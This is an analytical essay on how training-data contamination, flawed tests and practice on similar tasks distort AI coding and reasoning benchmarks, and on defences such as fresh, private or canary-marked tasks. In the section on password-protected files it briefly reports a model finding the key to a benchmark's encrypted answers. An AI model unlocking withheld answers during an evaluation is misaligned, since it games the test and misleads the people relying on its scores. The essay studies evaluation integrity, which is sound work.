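A code lock keeps out information that appears after the lock, but it can't remove what the model learned earlier. Suppose a Django developer fixed a bug in 2022, and a company trained a model on public code in 2025. In 2026 a builder locks an agent that uses this model and publishes the agent's hash. The hash will match on the day of the test, but the model may have learned the 2022 fix during training.

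So the important date is the model's training cutoff, after which no new material entered its training data.

| Test | Order of events | Could the contestant have learned the answers beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Micromouse, new maze | Builders finish the code, officials reveal the maze | No |
| K Prize | Companies train the models, entries close, users report the bugs | No |
| SWE-bench | Developers fix the bugs, companies train the models, builders lock the agents | Yes |

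A Micromouse team can't have learned a new maze in advance, but most SWE-bench issues are old enough to have been in models' training data. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 94% of the issues are older than the training cutoffs of the most common models.

A company can train on a benchmark's answers without downloading the benchmark. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that training sets usually include a recent copy of each software project. That copy contains any repair the project's developers accepted and kept. The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, contains more than 85% of the projects behind six bug-fixing benchmarks. For more than half of the tasks in those benchmarks, the repair is still in the project.

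Isolation during the test doesn't help with this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group runs the benchmark without network access or later code history, which stops an agent from looking up a repair but not from remembering it. (Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed".)

Training can give a model an advantage on a benchmark in three ways. The model may have read the answer, such as the accepted repair, read something about the answer, such as release notes or a forum discussion, or practised on many similar tasks. Removing the benchmark's own files from the training data removes only some copies of the answers.

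### OpenAI's audit

The best-known evidence of contamination is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and OpenAI traced this to the release notes for Django 4.1. The model was therefore using information from notes that nobody could have read while the developers were still working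 on the change.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the description, the official repair and the tests for each task. It then had up to 15 turns to get the other models to reveal what they had memorized, and it could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. Because GPT-5's prompts might have given away the answers, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed them by hand.

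All three models reproduced original repairs or details of the tasks. OpenAI published one example from each:

- **Gemini 3 Flash Preview** received only the number of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It named the problem and reproduced the repair, which replaces a `$` with `\Z` in two places.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of a sentence about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It produced the two lines that the developers had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned.
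- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a description of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the function, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because a task number contains no clue about the repair. The other two are weaker. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 gave the exact repair, but the model put the two lines before the code that looks for the username under other labels, such as `email`, so the function would stop before looking there. Opus quoted the code that the developers deleted. An agent working on that task would find the same lines in the files it was given, so the example mainly shows that Opus knew the old version of Astropy.

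OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. That seems right, but OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, so the audit doesn't show how widespread the contamination is.

#### Flawed tests are a separate problem

The same audit also found flawed tasks, a problem people easily confuse with contamination. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

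In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One task asks for a program to read Python type hints, but its test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that solves the problem and gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, a SymPy task describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

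These flaws would exist even if no model had ever seen the benchmark. New tasks can have them too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, all of which o3 had trouble with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. A flawed test rejects good repairs from an agent that has never seen the answer, while an agent that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97.00% by September 2026. That leaves 15 failures, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Newer models may be better at guessing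 what a hidden test requires, and some may find answers during the run, but memory is an obvious possible explanation.

### How many points exposure adds

A model can remember a repair that it could easily have worked out. Replacing `$` with `\Z` is a small change that most current agents would probably manage without having seen the answer. Evidence that a model has seen an answer therefore doesn't show that its score is too high.

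*Data Contamination* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment that measures memorization separately from its effect on test scores. The researchers put half of a test set, with its answers, into a small model's training data and left out the other half. They measured memorization by how well the model could reproduce the answers it had seen, and its effect by the difference in score between the two halves.

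For a whole benchmark, the effect depends on how many tasks the model remembers and how many of those it would otherwise fail. If it remembers a share *f* of the tasks, and memory raises its chance of success on them from *p* to *q*, the score rises by

*f* × (*q* − *p*)

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough value for *f*. People revealed the description of each SWE-bench Verified task to a model bit by bit and checked whether it came up with details it had not been told. Each model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, but often recalled only a file name or the general idea. On more than 18% of the tasks, each model recalled specific parts of the fix or the tests.

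Suppose an agent would solve 70% of the tasks without memory, and that memory guarantees success on 18% of them. If the remembered tasks are of average difficulty, its score rises by 0.18 × 0.3, or 5.4 percentage points. The same memories help a stronger agent less, adding only 1.8 points for one that would solve 90% without them.

#### Naming files without seeing the code

Several studies test memory by giving a model the bug report without the code and asking which file needs changing. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, left out reports that mentioned a file path or import statement. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 70% of the remaining SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 50% of more recent issues from the same projects and 47% of issues from other popular projects.

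An experienced Django developer could also guess many of the files, so 70% isn't suspicious in itself. The 20-point drop within the same projects is better evidence of contamination, because general familiarity with Django should help with new issues as well as old ones.

Prathifkumar and colleagues found a much larger gap. They compared SWE-bench Verified with 109 issues from January 2025 in SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds tasks, and with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects. These are the results for Claude 3.5:

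| What the model named | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench | BeetleBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edited file, from the report alone | 65% | 17% | 12% |
| At least one edited file, from the report alone | 73% | 35% | 43% |
| Every edited file, with a list of all files | 76% | 43% | 21% |
| At least one edited file, with a list of all files | 84% | 87% | 69% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first row, but that comparison is probably unfair. When a repair changes only one file, naming one file is the same as naming every file. The difference between the last two rows therefore means that at least 44% of the SWE-rebench repairs and 48% of the BeetleBox repairs changed more than one file. For SWE-bench Verified, the figure could be as low as 8%, which would make it much easier to name every file changed in a repair.

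The last row matters most for scores, because an agent can always list the files in a project. With that list, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the new SWE-rebench issues than on SWE-bench Verified. The model may well remember the old tasks, but once it had the list, that memory helped little in finding a first file to look at.

#### Disguising the code

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on actual repairs. They kept the bugs and the tests the same but disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.

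With the full disguise, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak.

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores because it made the code unfamiliar to the models. They were not simply recognising the wording of a test question, since rewording the bug reports made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and arrived at the same repair.

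Not all of that loss should count as contamination. Knowing Django well makes someone a better Django programmer, and that programmer would also be slower if someone renamed everything.

To check that the disguise didn't simply make the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also tried it on 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) either way. This is encouraging, but if the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as before, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small.

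#### Removing the tasks a model has probably seen

Wu and colleagues first tested whether a model could complete distinctive snippets of code from a project. Success suggests that the project was in the model's training data. They then checked whether the repair was still in the project at the training cutoff. If both were true, they treated the task as seen and removed it.

For most of the ten leading agents in October 2025, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. Their scores on the remaining tasks were between 4 and 8 points lower. But the remaining tasks were also harder. Tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour make up 9% of the full benchmark and 15% of the 174. Giving each level of difficulty the same weight as in the full benchmark removes a good part of the drop:

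| Agent | All 500 tasks | Tasks probably not seen | Same tasks, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

These two agents had the smallest and largest drops of the ten. After the adjustment, the estimated inflation is about 1 point for the first and 5 for the second.

Wu and colleagues also report that contamination matters more on difficult tasks, since every leading agent lost at least a fifth of its success rate on tasks that take one to four hours. This is plausible because memory helps most when an agent would otherwise fail. However, at most 25 of these tasks remained after the removal, so one or two lucky repairs would noticeably change an agent's success rate.

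The method can also miss contamination. It counts a task as unseen if developers later replaced the repair, even though the model may have read an older copy of the code or a discussion of the bug. It might not have caught the Django release notes that helped GPT-5.2.

The drop was much larger for older models. The best agent from 2023 lost 42.5% of its success rate when the seen tasks were removed, compared with 5.2% for the best from 2025. Newer models were probably trained on at least as much of the benchmark, but they can solve more of it without relying on memorization.

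#### Tests where age made no difference

Some studies of other benchmarks find no clear advantage on older tasks. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published research findings, found no consistent difference in scores between papers from before and after the training cutoff after adjusting for difficulty, but it had only 40 tasks and the scores varied widely. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), models did at least as well on compiler bugs fixed after the models' release as on older ones. But experts rejected every repair of the newer bugs from one of the two harnesses, even though the repairs had passed the tests.

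*PROBE* (2026) found no sign that agents preferred bugs with earlier or later fixes. It also explains the main weakness of such comparisons, which is that they work only if some fixes came before the model's training cutoff and others came after. If a model has seen all the fixes, or none of them, their age should make no difference.

Contamination seems most likely to inflate strong agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by a few points. That is enough to reverse the order of two close competitors, so OpenAI had good reason to stop using the benchmark to compare the best models. But its statement that better scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" goes further than the evidence, at least if it covers the benchmark's whole history, because a few points gained from memorization can't account for most of a rise from 2% to more than 80%.

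### Practice on similar tasks

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing the test tasks or reading about them. ARC Prize (2025) reported a sign of this in Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. Language models receive ARC-AGI's coloured grids as numbers. While working on a puzzle, Gemini referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or any colours.

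This is unlikely to be a lucky guess, because someone who knew the ten colours but not their numbers would get both right once in 90 tries on average. The model must have been trained on ARC-AGI material and recognised the format from the numbers alone.

However, the colour code is in the public material, which anyone may study, so the model could know it without having seen any private puzzles. ARC Prize suspects that models have trained on so many similar puzzles that the private ones are no longer new to them. It can't tell whether companies did this on purpose, or how much it helped. An updated version of Deep Think later scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

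*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could produce this much practice. The company asks a model to invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, and a program checks the solutions. The company then trains the model on the reasoning that worked and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model may have seen most of the ideas in the private set in some form. Keeping the private puzzles secret doesn't prevent this, because the company doesn't need to see them.

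#### An experiment with rewritten questions

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested how much similar questions help. They first searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that would teach a model to solve a particular test question. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different function that does the same. Every MBPP question had at least one such match, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a site for programming contests.

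The usual filters detect matching text, so they miss nearly all of these examples. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together removed less than 1% of the MBPP matches.

The researchers then trained three small models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were rewritten questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test based on short stories. On the other half, which they had not rewritten, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without these examples. So training on rewritten versions of some of a benchmark's questions can raise the score on the rest. The rewritten questions made up 5% of the training examples, which is a fairly high share for one kind of puzzle.

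It is less clear whether the models learned anything more general. In a related experiment with Olmo 3, training on rewritten MuSR questions added about 20 points on MuSR and almost nothing on another set of detective stories. But Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those stories, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. Practice on MBPP did carry over, raising the score on HumanEval, a different set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

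### When practice counts as contamination

Researchers disagree on whether training on material of the same kind as a benchmark counts as contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as "not contamination". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the word when a benchmark's practice examples are in the training data. It compares a model that has seen three school maths questions, and may have to reason about the next one, with a model that has seen 10,000 and may only need to follow a familiar pattern.

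Micromouse builders routinely practise on old mazes, and nobody considers it cheating. Practice improves a mouse's cornering and search, which are abilities the contest is meant to reward. The mouse still has to find the walls of the new maze during the contest, because it can't learn their positions from old mazes.

Since maze designers have recognisable styles, practice could also give a mouse a narrower advantage. If the best route nearly always approached the goal from the same side, for example, a builder could program the mouse to search that side first. The mouse would then win more often without being better at exploring.

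I would therefore call it contamination when a model has trained on the test tasks, their answers or rewritten versions of them, and practice when somebody wrote the training tasks without using the test. This fits the usual meaning of a leak, but it doesn't settle what a score means, because a score can rise for the wrong reason even on questions that never leaked. In the MuSR experiment, some models improved nearly as much on the questions with no rewritten versions as on the others.

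Whether training on similar tasks undermines a score depends on what people claim the score shows. SWE-bench is supposed to measure skill at repairing software. If a model has practised on a million other repairs and can now repair new bugs, it has that skill, just as a programmer does after years of work. But ARC-AGI is meant to test how well a system copes with something unfamiliar. If a model has practised on a million similar puzzles, its 84.6% may reflect real skill at those puzzles, but it is poor evidence that the model could cope with a new kind of problem.

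Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a possible reason not to worry about this. If companies can train models on every common kind of task, it may not matter in practice whether the models can handle unfamiliar ones. I find that fairly persuasive for routine software repairs, but less so for research or any other work where the next problem may not resemble the earlier ones.

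## Fresh tasks and other defences against contamination

Outsiders can't remove answers from a model that has already learned them, so most defences change the tasks. An organiser can write the tasks after training has ended, keep them private, or mark the files so that AI companies can filter them out of their training data. With small models, an organiser can take over the training.

### Tasks newer than the model

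Researchers at Nebius, a cloud-computing company, built SWE-rebench to produce a steady supply of tasks like those in SWE-bench. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe an automatic process with four stages:

1. **Collection.** A program downloads about 450,000 pull requests linked to GitHub issues. It keeps those that resolved a single issue, changed the tests and touched no more than 15 files, along with a few other conditions. About 153,400 remain.
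2. **Installation.** A language model reads each project's setup files and writes instructions for installing it. This works for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
3. **Testing.** A program runs the same before-and-after check as in SWE-bench.
4. **Quality rating.** A model trained on the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified judges whether the report is clear, how hard the task is and whether the tests are fair.

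This produced 21,336 tasks, 294 of which became the first benchmark.

The quality rating is the weakest stage. In a check on 413 examples, the model's rating of clarity matched the human rating 79% of the time. But 329 of the examples had the same human rating, so always giving that rating would have matched 80% of the time. On the fairness of the tests, the model was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. SWE-rebench therefore probably has more unsolvable tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower scores on it.

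#### How long the protection lasts

Suppose a company releases a model's weights on 1 March, engineers write new tasks on 15 March, and an organiser tests the model on 20 March. The model can't have learned the tasks in training, because the engineers wrote them after its weights were final.

In June the company releases a new model. If the organiser published the tasks in March, the new model may have trained on them, though they are still safe for the March model. To compare the two models fairly, the organiser needs to run both on tasks written after the June release.

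The SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) follows this logic and warns readers when a score includes tasks older than the model's release. Its February 2026 tasks date from 1 February to 1 March. Of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, only GPT-5.2 has a safe score under the rule, because the listed version is dated 11 December 2025, before any of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 is dated 5 March 2026, after all of them. There is no sign that GPT-5.4 benefited from its later date, as it scored 62.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 64.4%.

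SWE-rebench could have used each company's stated training cutoff instead of the model's release date. More tasks would then count as safe, because training data usually ends months before release. But outsiders can't check a stated cutoff, and it may leave out newer material used in later rounds of training, whereas a release date is public. For an open-weight model, a hash can confirm that the file hasn't changed since release. For a hosted model, outsiders still have to take the company's word for that.

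The stricter rule discards good evidence. If GPT-5.4's training data ended in 2025, its February score is uncontaminated, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm when the data ended.

#### What the new tasks showed

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open-weight models with the same harness on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the new tasks. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 dropped the most, from 39.7% to 21.3%, while Qwen2.5-72B dropped only from 11.3% to 9.3%.

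Some of that drop could come from unclear reports and unfair tests. Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative. From its December version to its March version, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 35.2% to 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified but went from 21.9% to 21.3% on the new tasks. Contamination would produce an improvement that appears only on the old public tasks. However, the March version was 2.6 points ahead on tasks from January 2025, so the evidence is mixed.

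Scores from early 2026 allow a similar comparison. In SWE-bench's Bash Only list, every model attempts the Verified tasks with the same simple harness. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) gives the scores from that list, and AI-Radar (2026) reports most of SWE-rebench's January results.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January tasks | SWE-rebench, February tasks |
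|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 37.9% | 58.5% |

The gap from the Verified score was 24 to 36 points in January and 10 to 21 points a month later. The models' memory of SWE-bench Verified hadn't changed between the two months, so 14 to 21 points of the January gap must have had a cause other than contamination.

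Comparing models with each other avoids some of this trouble, because they all face the same new tasks. MiniMax M2.5 was level with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 12 points behind on the January tasks and 11 behind on the February ones. That suggests MiniMax was better prepared for the old benchmark, through memory or practice. But Opus's lead was only about six tasks each month, and the reasoning settings differed between the two benchmarks.

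#### Keeping the supply going

Fresh tasks soon become training material, so later models need to be tested on newer tasks. By June 2026, 860 of the tasks on the *SWE-rebench leaderboard* were available to download with everything needed to run them (Andriushchenko, 2026). *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extends the process to 20 programming languages and releases more than 32,000 tasks specifically for training agents.

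Somebody also has to keep producing new tasks. LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, added a new set every quarter, ending with the set for July to September 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* points out that anyone who wants an uncontaminated test of a 2026 model now has to collect newer contest problems and apply the same method to them.

Monthly sets are also small. With 57 tasks, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points. The top 20 entries for February were all within 7.3 points of one another, so their order is weak evidence of which would do best on other tasks. SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes one with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. That lowers the standard error to about 4.5 points, but some of the tasks then predate a model released in April, which could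 have trained on them.

### Questions about the future

In a forecasting benchmark, the answer doesn't exist yet when the agent submits a forecast. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores probability estimates for future events once the results are known. The protein contest CAFA 5 worked in much the same way, except that the missing answers were unknown facts about nature rather than future events.

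Suppose an agent states on 20 March that there is a 70% chance of a central bank cutting interest rates by 1 June. The organiser records the forecast and waits. It doesn't matter when the agent's training ended, and the agent can use the live web, because no page contains the answer. A common way to score the forecast is the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agent scores 0.09 if the bank cuts rates and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better.

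A good forecaster can easily be unlucky, so a forecasting benchmark needs many questions. If the true chance is 70% on every question, an agent that always answers 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one that always answers 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the organiser would need roughly 340 unrelated questions before the expected difference of 0.01 reached two standard errors.

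An agent can also copy the odds from a betting market, which takes very little forecasting skill. The organiser can allow for this by reporting the market's score next to the agent's.

The protection disappears once the events have happened. Reusing last year's questions gives the organiser results immediately, but a new model may have read about the events in training or may find them through a web search, even if it is told to pretend that the date is 20 March. Forecasting is also a fairly narrow ability, so a good score would be weak evidence that an agent can repair software.

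### Tasks written or kept in private

SWE-Bench Pro uses software licences and private code to guard against contamination. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), its public tasks come only from projects with the GPL or similar licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The designers expected this requirement to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. They took other tasks from private code they bought from startups.

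A licence doesn't stop anyone from copying public code, so the models still need to be tested for contamination. OpenAI tested them on SWE-Bench Pro with the same kind of probe it used in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. It found some contamination, but the cases were "significantly rarer and less egregious", and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI published no figures, so we can't tell how much rarer they were. In February 2026 it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

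#### The trouble with the grading

A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, objected the next day. Its author had audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, partly because some tests required the exact class names the developers had chosen, much like the `get_annotation` test in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI later audited the tasks itself and agreed that there was a serious problem. As OpenAI describes it, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. They found 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of the set, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

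The engineers said the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was a fault that let bad repairs pass. About 25% had other faults, most of which would tend to fail a good repair. A model that failed all of that 25% and passed everything else would score about 75%, yet the leading model had already reached 80.3%. It must have passed at least 5% of the tasks despite these other faults, and memory is one possible reason.

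Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure directly how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge repairs. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that the tests rejected 24% of correct repairs and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in the result, used only 30 tasks from each benchmark, and let an AI model decide which repairs were correct.

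The current version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), came out in October. Its makers reviewed all 731 public tasks, discarded 89 and repaired 391 of the remaining 642. They changed or removed about two-thirds of the set, roughly twice the share that OpenAI had called broken, though some repairs may have been minor. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. They checked each repaired task by having it solved again without access to the official solution. The new version also has a separate set of 51 hard tasks.

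#### Writing tasks from scratch

Much of the trouble with SWE-Bench Pro comes from reusing reports and tests that developers wrote for one another. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, avoids this by asking experts in each field to write new tasks in private. Trained reviewers judge the finished work as a whole, so an answer doesn't fail because it uses an unexpected name. OpenAI admits this approach takes a lot of resources. Its own models compete on GDPval, so other companies have to trust it to keep the tasks away from the people who train those models.

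Epoch AI says the software benchmark DeepSWE uses 113 new tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve never submits the task solutions to those projects, so the solutions don't end up in the public code that companies collect for training.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks written by practising engineers and withholds 76 of them. The grader has to give the official solution full marks and the untouched project zero. For nearly half of the tasks, it also has to classify lazy or deliberately misleading solutions correctly. These checks would have caught many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. But Pigott ran seven models on the tasks, including hosted ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the descriptions of the withheld tasks have already passed through the model providers' servers, which makes them semi-private in ARC Prize's sense.

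Private material is expensive, so the task sets are small. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from real companies and has only ten tasks. The best agent solved 38.8%. Specific Labs ran each of eight combinations of model and harness eight times on every task, for a total of 640 runs, which averages out much of the random variation between runs. The choice of tasks could still give that score a standard error of up to 15 points.

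### Marked and password-protected files

An organiser who publishes tasks can put a canary string in every file. This is a long random code that appears nowhere else. An AI company can search its training data for the code and delete every file that contains it.

The code can also help detect whether a model trained on a marked file. If the model can complete the code from the first few characters, it almost certainly did, because a long random code is too hard to guess. Failure to complete it proves little, since the model may have learned the tasks without memorising the code.

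Canary strings work only if companies filter their training data for them, and only on copies that still contain the string. A blog post that discusses one task probably leaves the string out. Adding canary strings to SWE-bench would have been too late, because Django's developers published their fixes years before anyone chose them for a benchmark.

A password-protected archive gives somewhat better protection, because web crawlers can't read it. OpenAI recommends both passwords and strict filtering for canary strings. But a person can still unlock the archive and post its contents, and so can a capable agent if the password is public. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when it found the key to BrowseComp's encrypted answers.

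### Training by the organiser

The 2019 MineRL contest went much further than a code lock. Teams had to write a program that could learn to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps such as gathering wood and making tools. In the final round, they handed in their training code and the organisers trained every agent from scratch.

The organisers also changed how the game looked. Each agent had four days on a single machine with one graphics processor, and 8 million steps in the game, and none found a diamond. A team could choose how its agent learned but couldn't bring in weights it had trained at home. This extended the lock to the learning itself, so weights from months of secret training would have been useless.

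An organiser could not do this with a frontier model. Four days on one processor is 96 processor-hours. A company that trains a model on 20,000 processors for three months uses about 43 million processor-hours, or 450,000 times as many. The company would also have to hand over its training data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Even then, the organiser would need to remove the test answers, including paraphrased copies, from an enormous collection of text. The MineRL organisers knew what the agents could learn from because they had supplied the recordings of human play, whereas a frontier model learns from a large part of the public web. Organisers can still retrain small models, or repeat the last stage of training on an open-weight model, though nobody outside the company that made the open-weight model can check its earlier training.

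### Watching the gap between public and hidden scores

ARC Prize's comparison of public and hidden scores can reveal contamination, but equal scores don't rule it out. Suppose the two sets are equally hard and a model that has seen neither scores 50% on both. If its makers train it on the public tasks, it might score 60% on those and still 50% on the hidden ones. If the hidden tasks then leak into its training data too, it might score 60% on both.

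A gap of zero could therefore mean that a model has seen none of the tasks or all of them. The narrowing gap that ARC Prize watches for is a warning only once companies have had time to train on the public tasks. When a new benchmark's public tasks have just come out, a widening gap would be the warning sign.

Making the hidden tasks different in kind from the public ones adds some protection, because a model that has practised on thousands of puzzles in the public style gains less if the hidden puzzles depend on other ideas. But the gap between public and hidden scores then also reflects the difference between the tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, the public tasks are easier, and ARC Prize accepts a gap of up to 10 points when it verifies an outside team's result.

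One way to separate these effects is to run open-weight models released before either set existed. If they typically score 8 points lower on the hidden tasks, an 8-point gap for a new model is no cause for concern, but a 25-point gap probably means it has an advantage on the public tasks. This is only a rough guide, because the natural gap may be different for stronger models.

### Comparing one round with the next

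Replacing the tasks makes it harder to measure progress. Between January and February 2026, Kimi K2.5's score on SWE-rebench rose from 37.9% to 58.5% without any new training. The tasks had changed, but SWE-rebench had also removed a limit of 80 steps, dropped the worked demonstrations from the prompt and, for some tasks, started giving agents the names of the functions that the tests would call. Each change was reasonable, but together they make it impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the new tasks. Running one model on the February tasks under the January rules would have helped to separate the effects of the tasks and the rules.

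New tasks affect some models more than others, so a fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on the old and new versions of its coding benchmark. The new version has larger tasks and stricter marking. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by 9 points, from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon's fell by 21, from 47.5% to 26.3%. SWE-2 dropped from third of the six to last.

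The most reliable way to link scores between rounds is to run old agents on the new tasks. This is fairly easy when builders have submitted their agents, as in the K Prize. It is harder with hosted models because companies eventually withdraw them, and every extra run costs money. SWE-rebench regularly retires older models, so 63 of the 97 entries on its leaderboard have no score for February.

An organiser can also keep some old tasks in use. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that leaderboards should publish their audits and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The 251 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 that needed no repair could allow a rough comparison with earlier scores, although the makers also tightened every task's grader.

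Even a contaminated benchmark can show a broad trend. Wu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take an engineer between 15 minutes and an hour. They found that removing the tasks models had probably seen cut the 2023 success rate by 55.8% but hardly changed the 2025 rate. But an old set stops being useful as a link once models solve nearly all of it, as they now do on SWE-bench Verified.

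Micromouse has the same limitation: KOGUMA-CHAN's run of 6.308 seconds at APEC in 2026 can't be compared directly with a time from another year's maze. This does no harm in Micromouse, because the contest only has to rank the mice competing that day. But an AI company that wants to show that its new model is better than last year's has to enter both models in the same contest.
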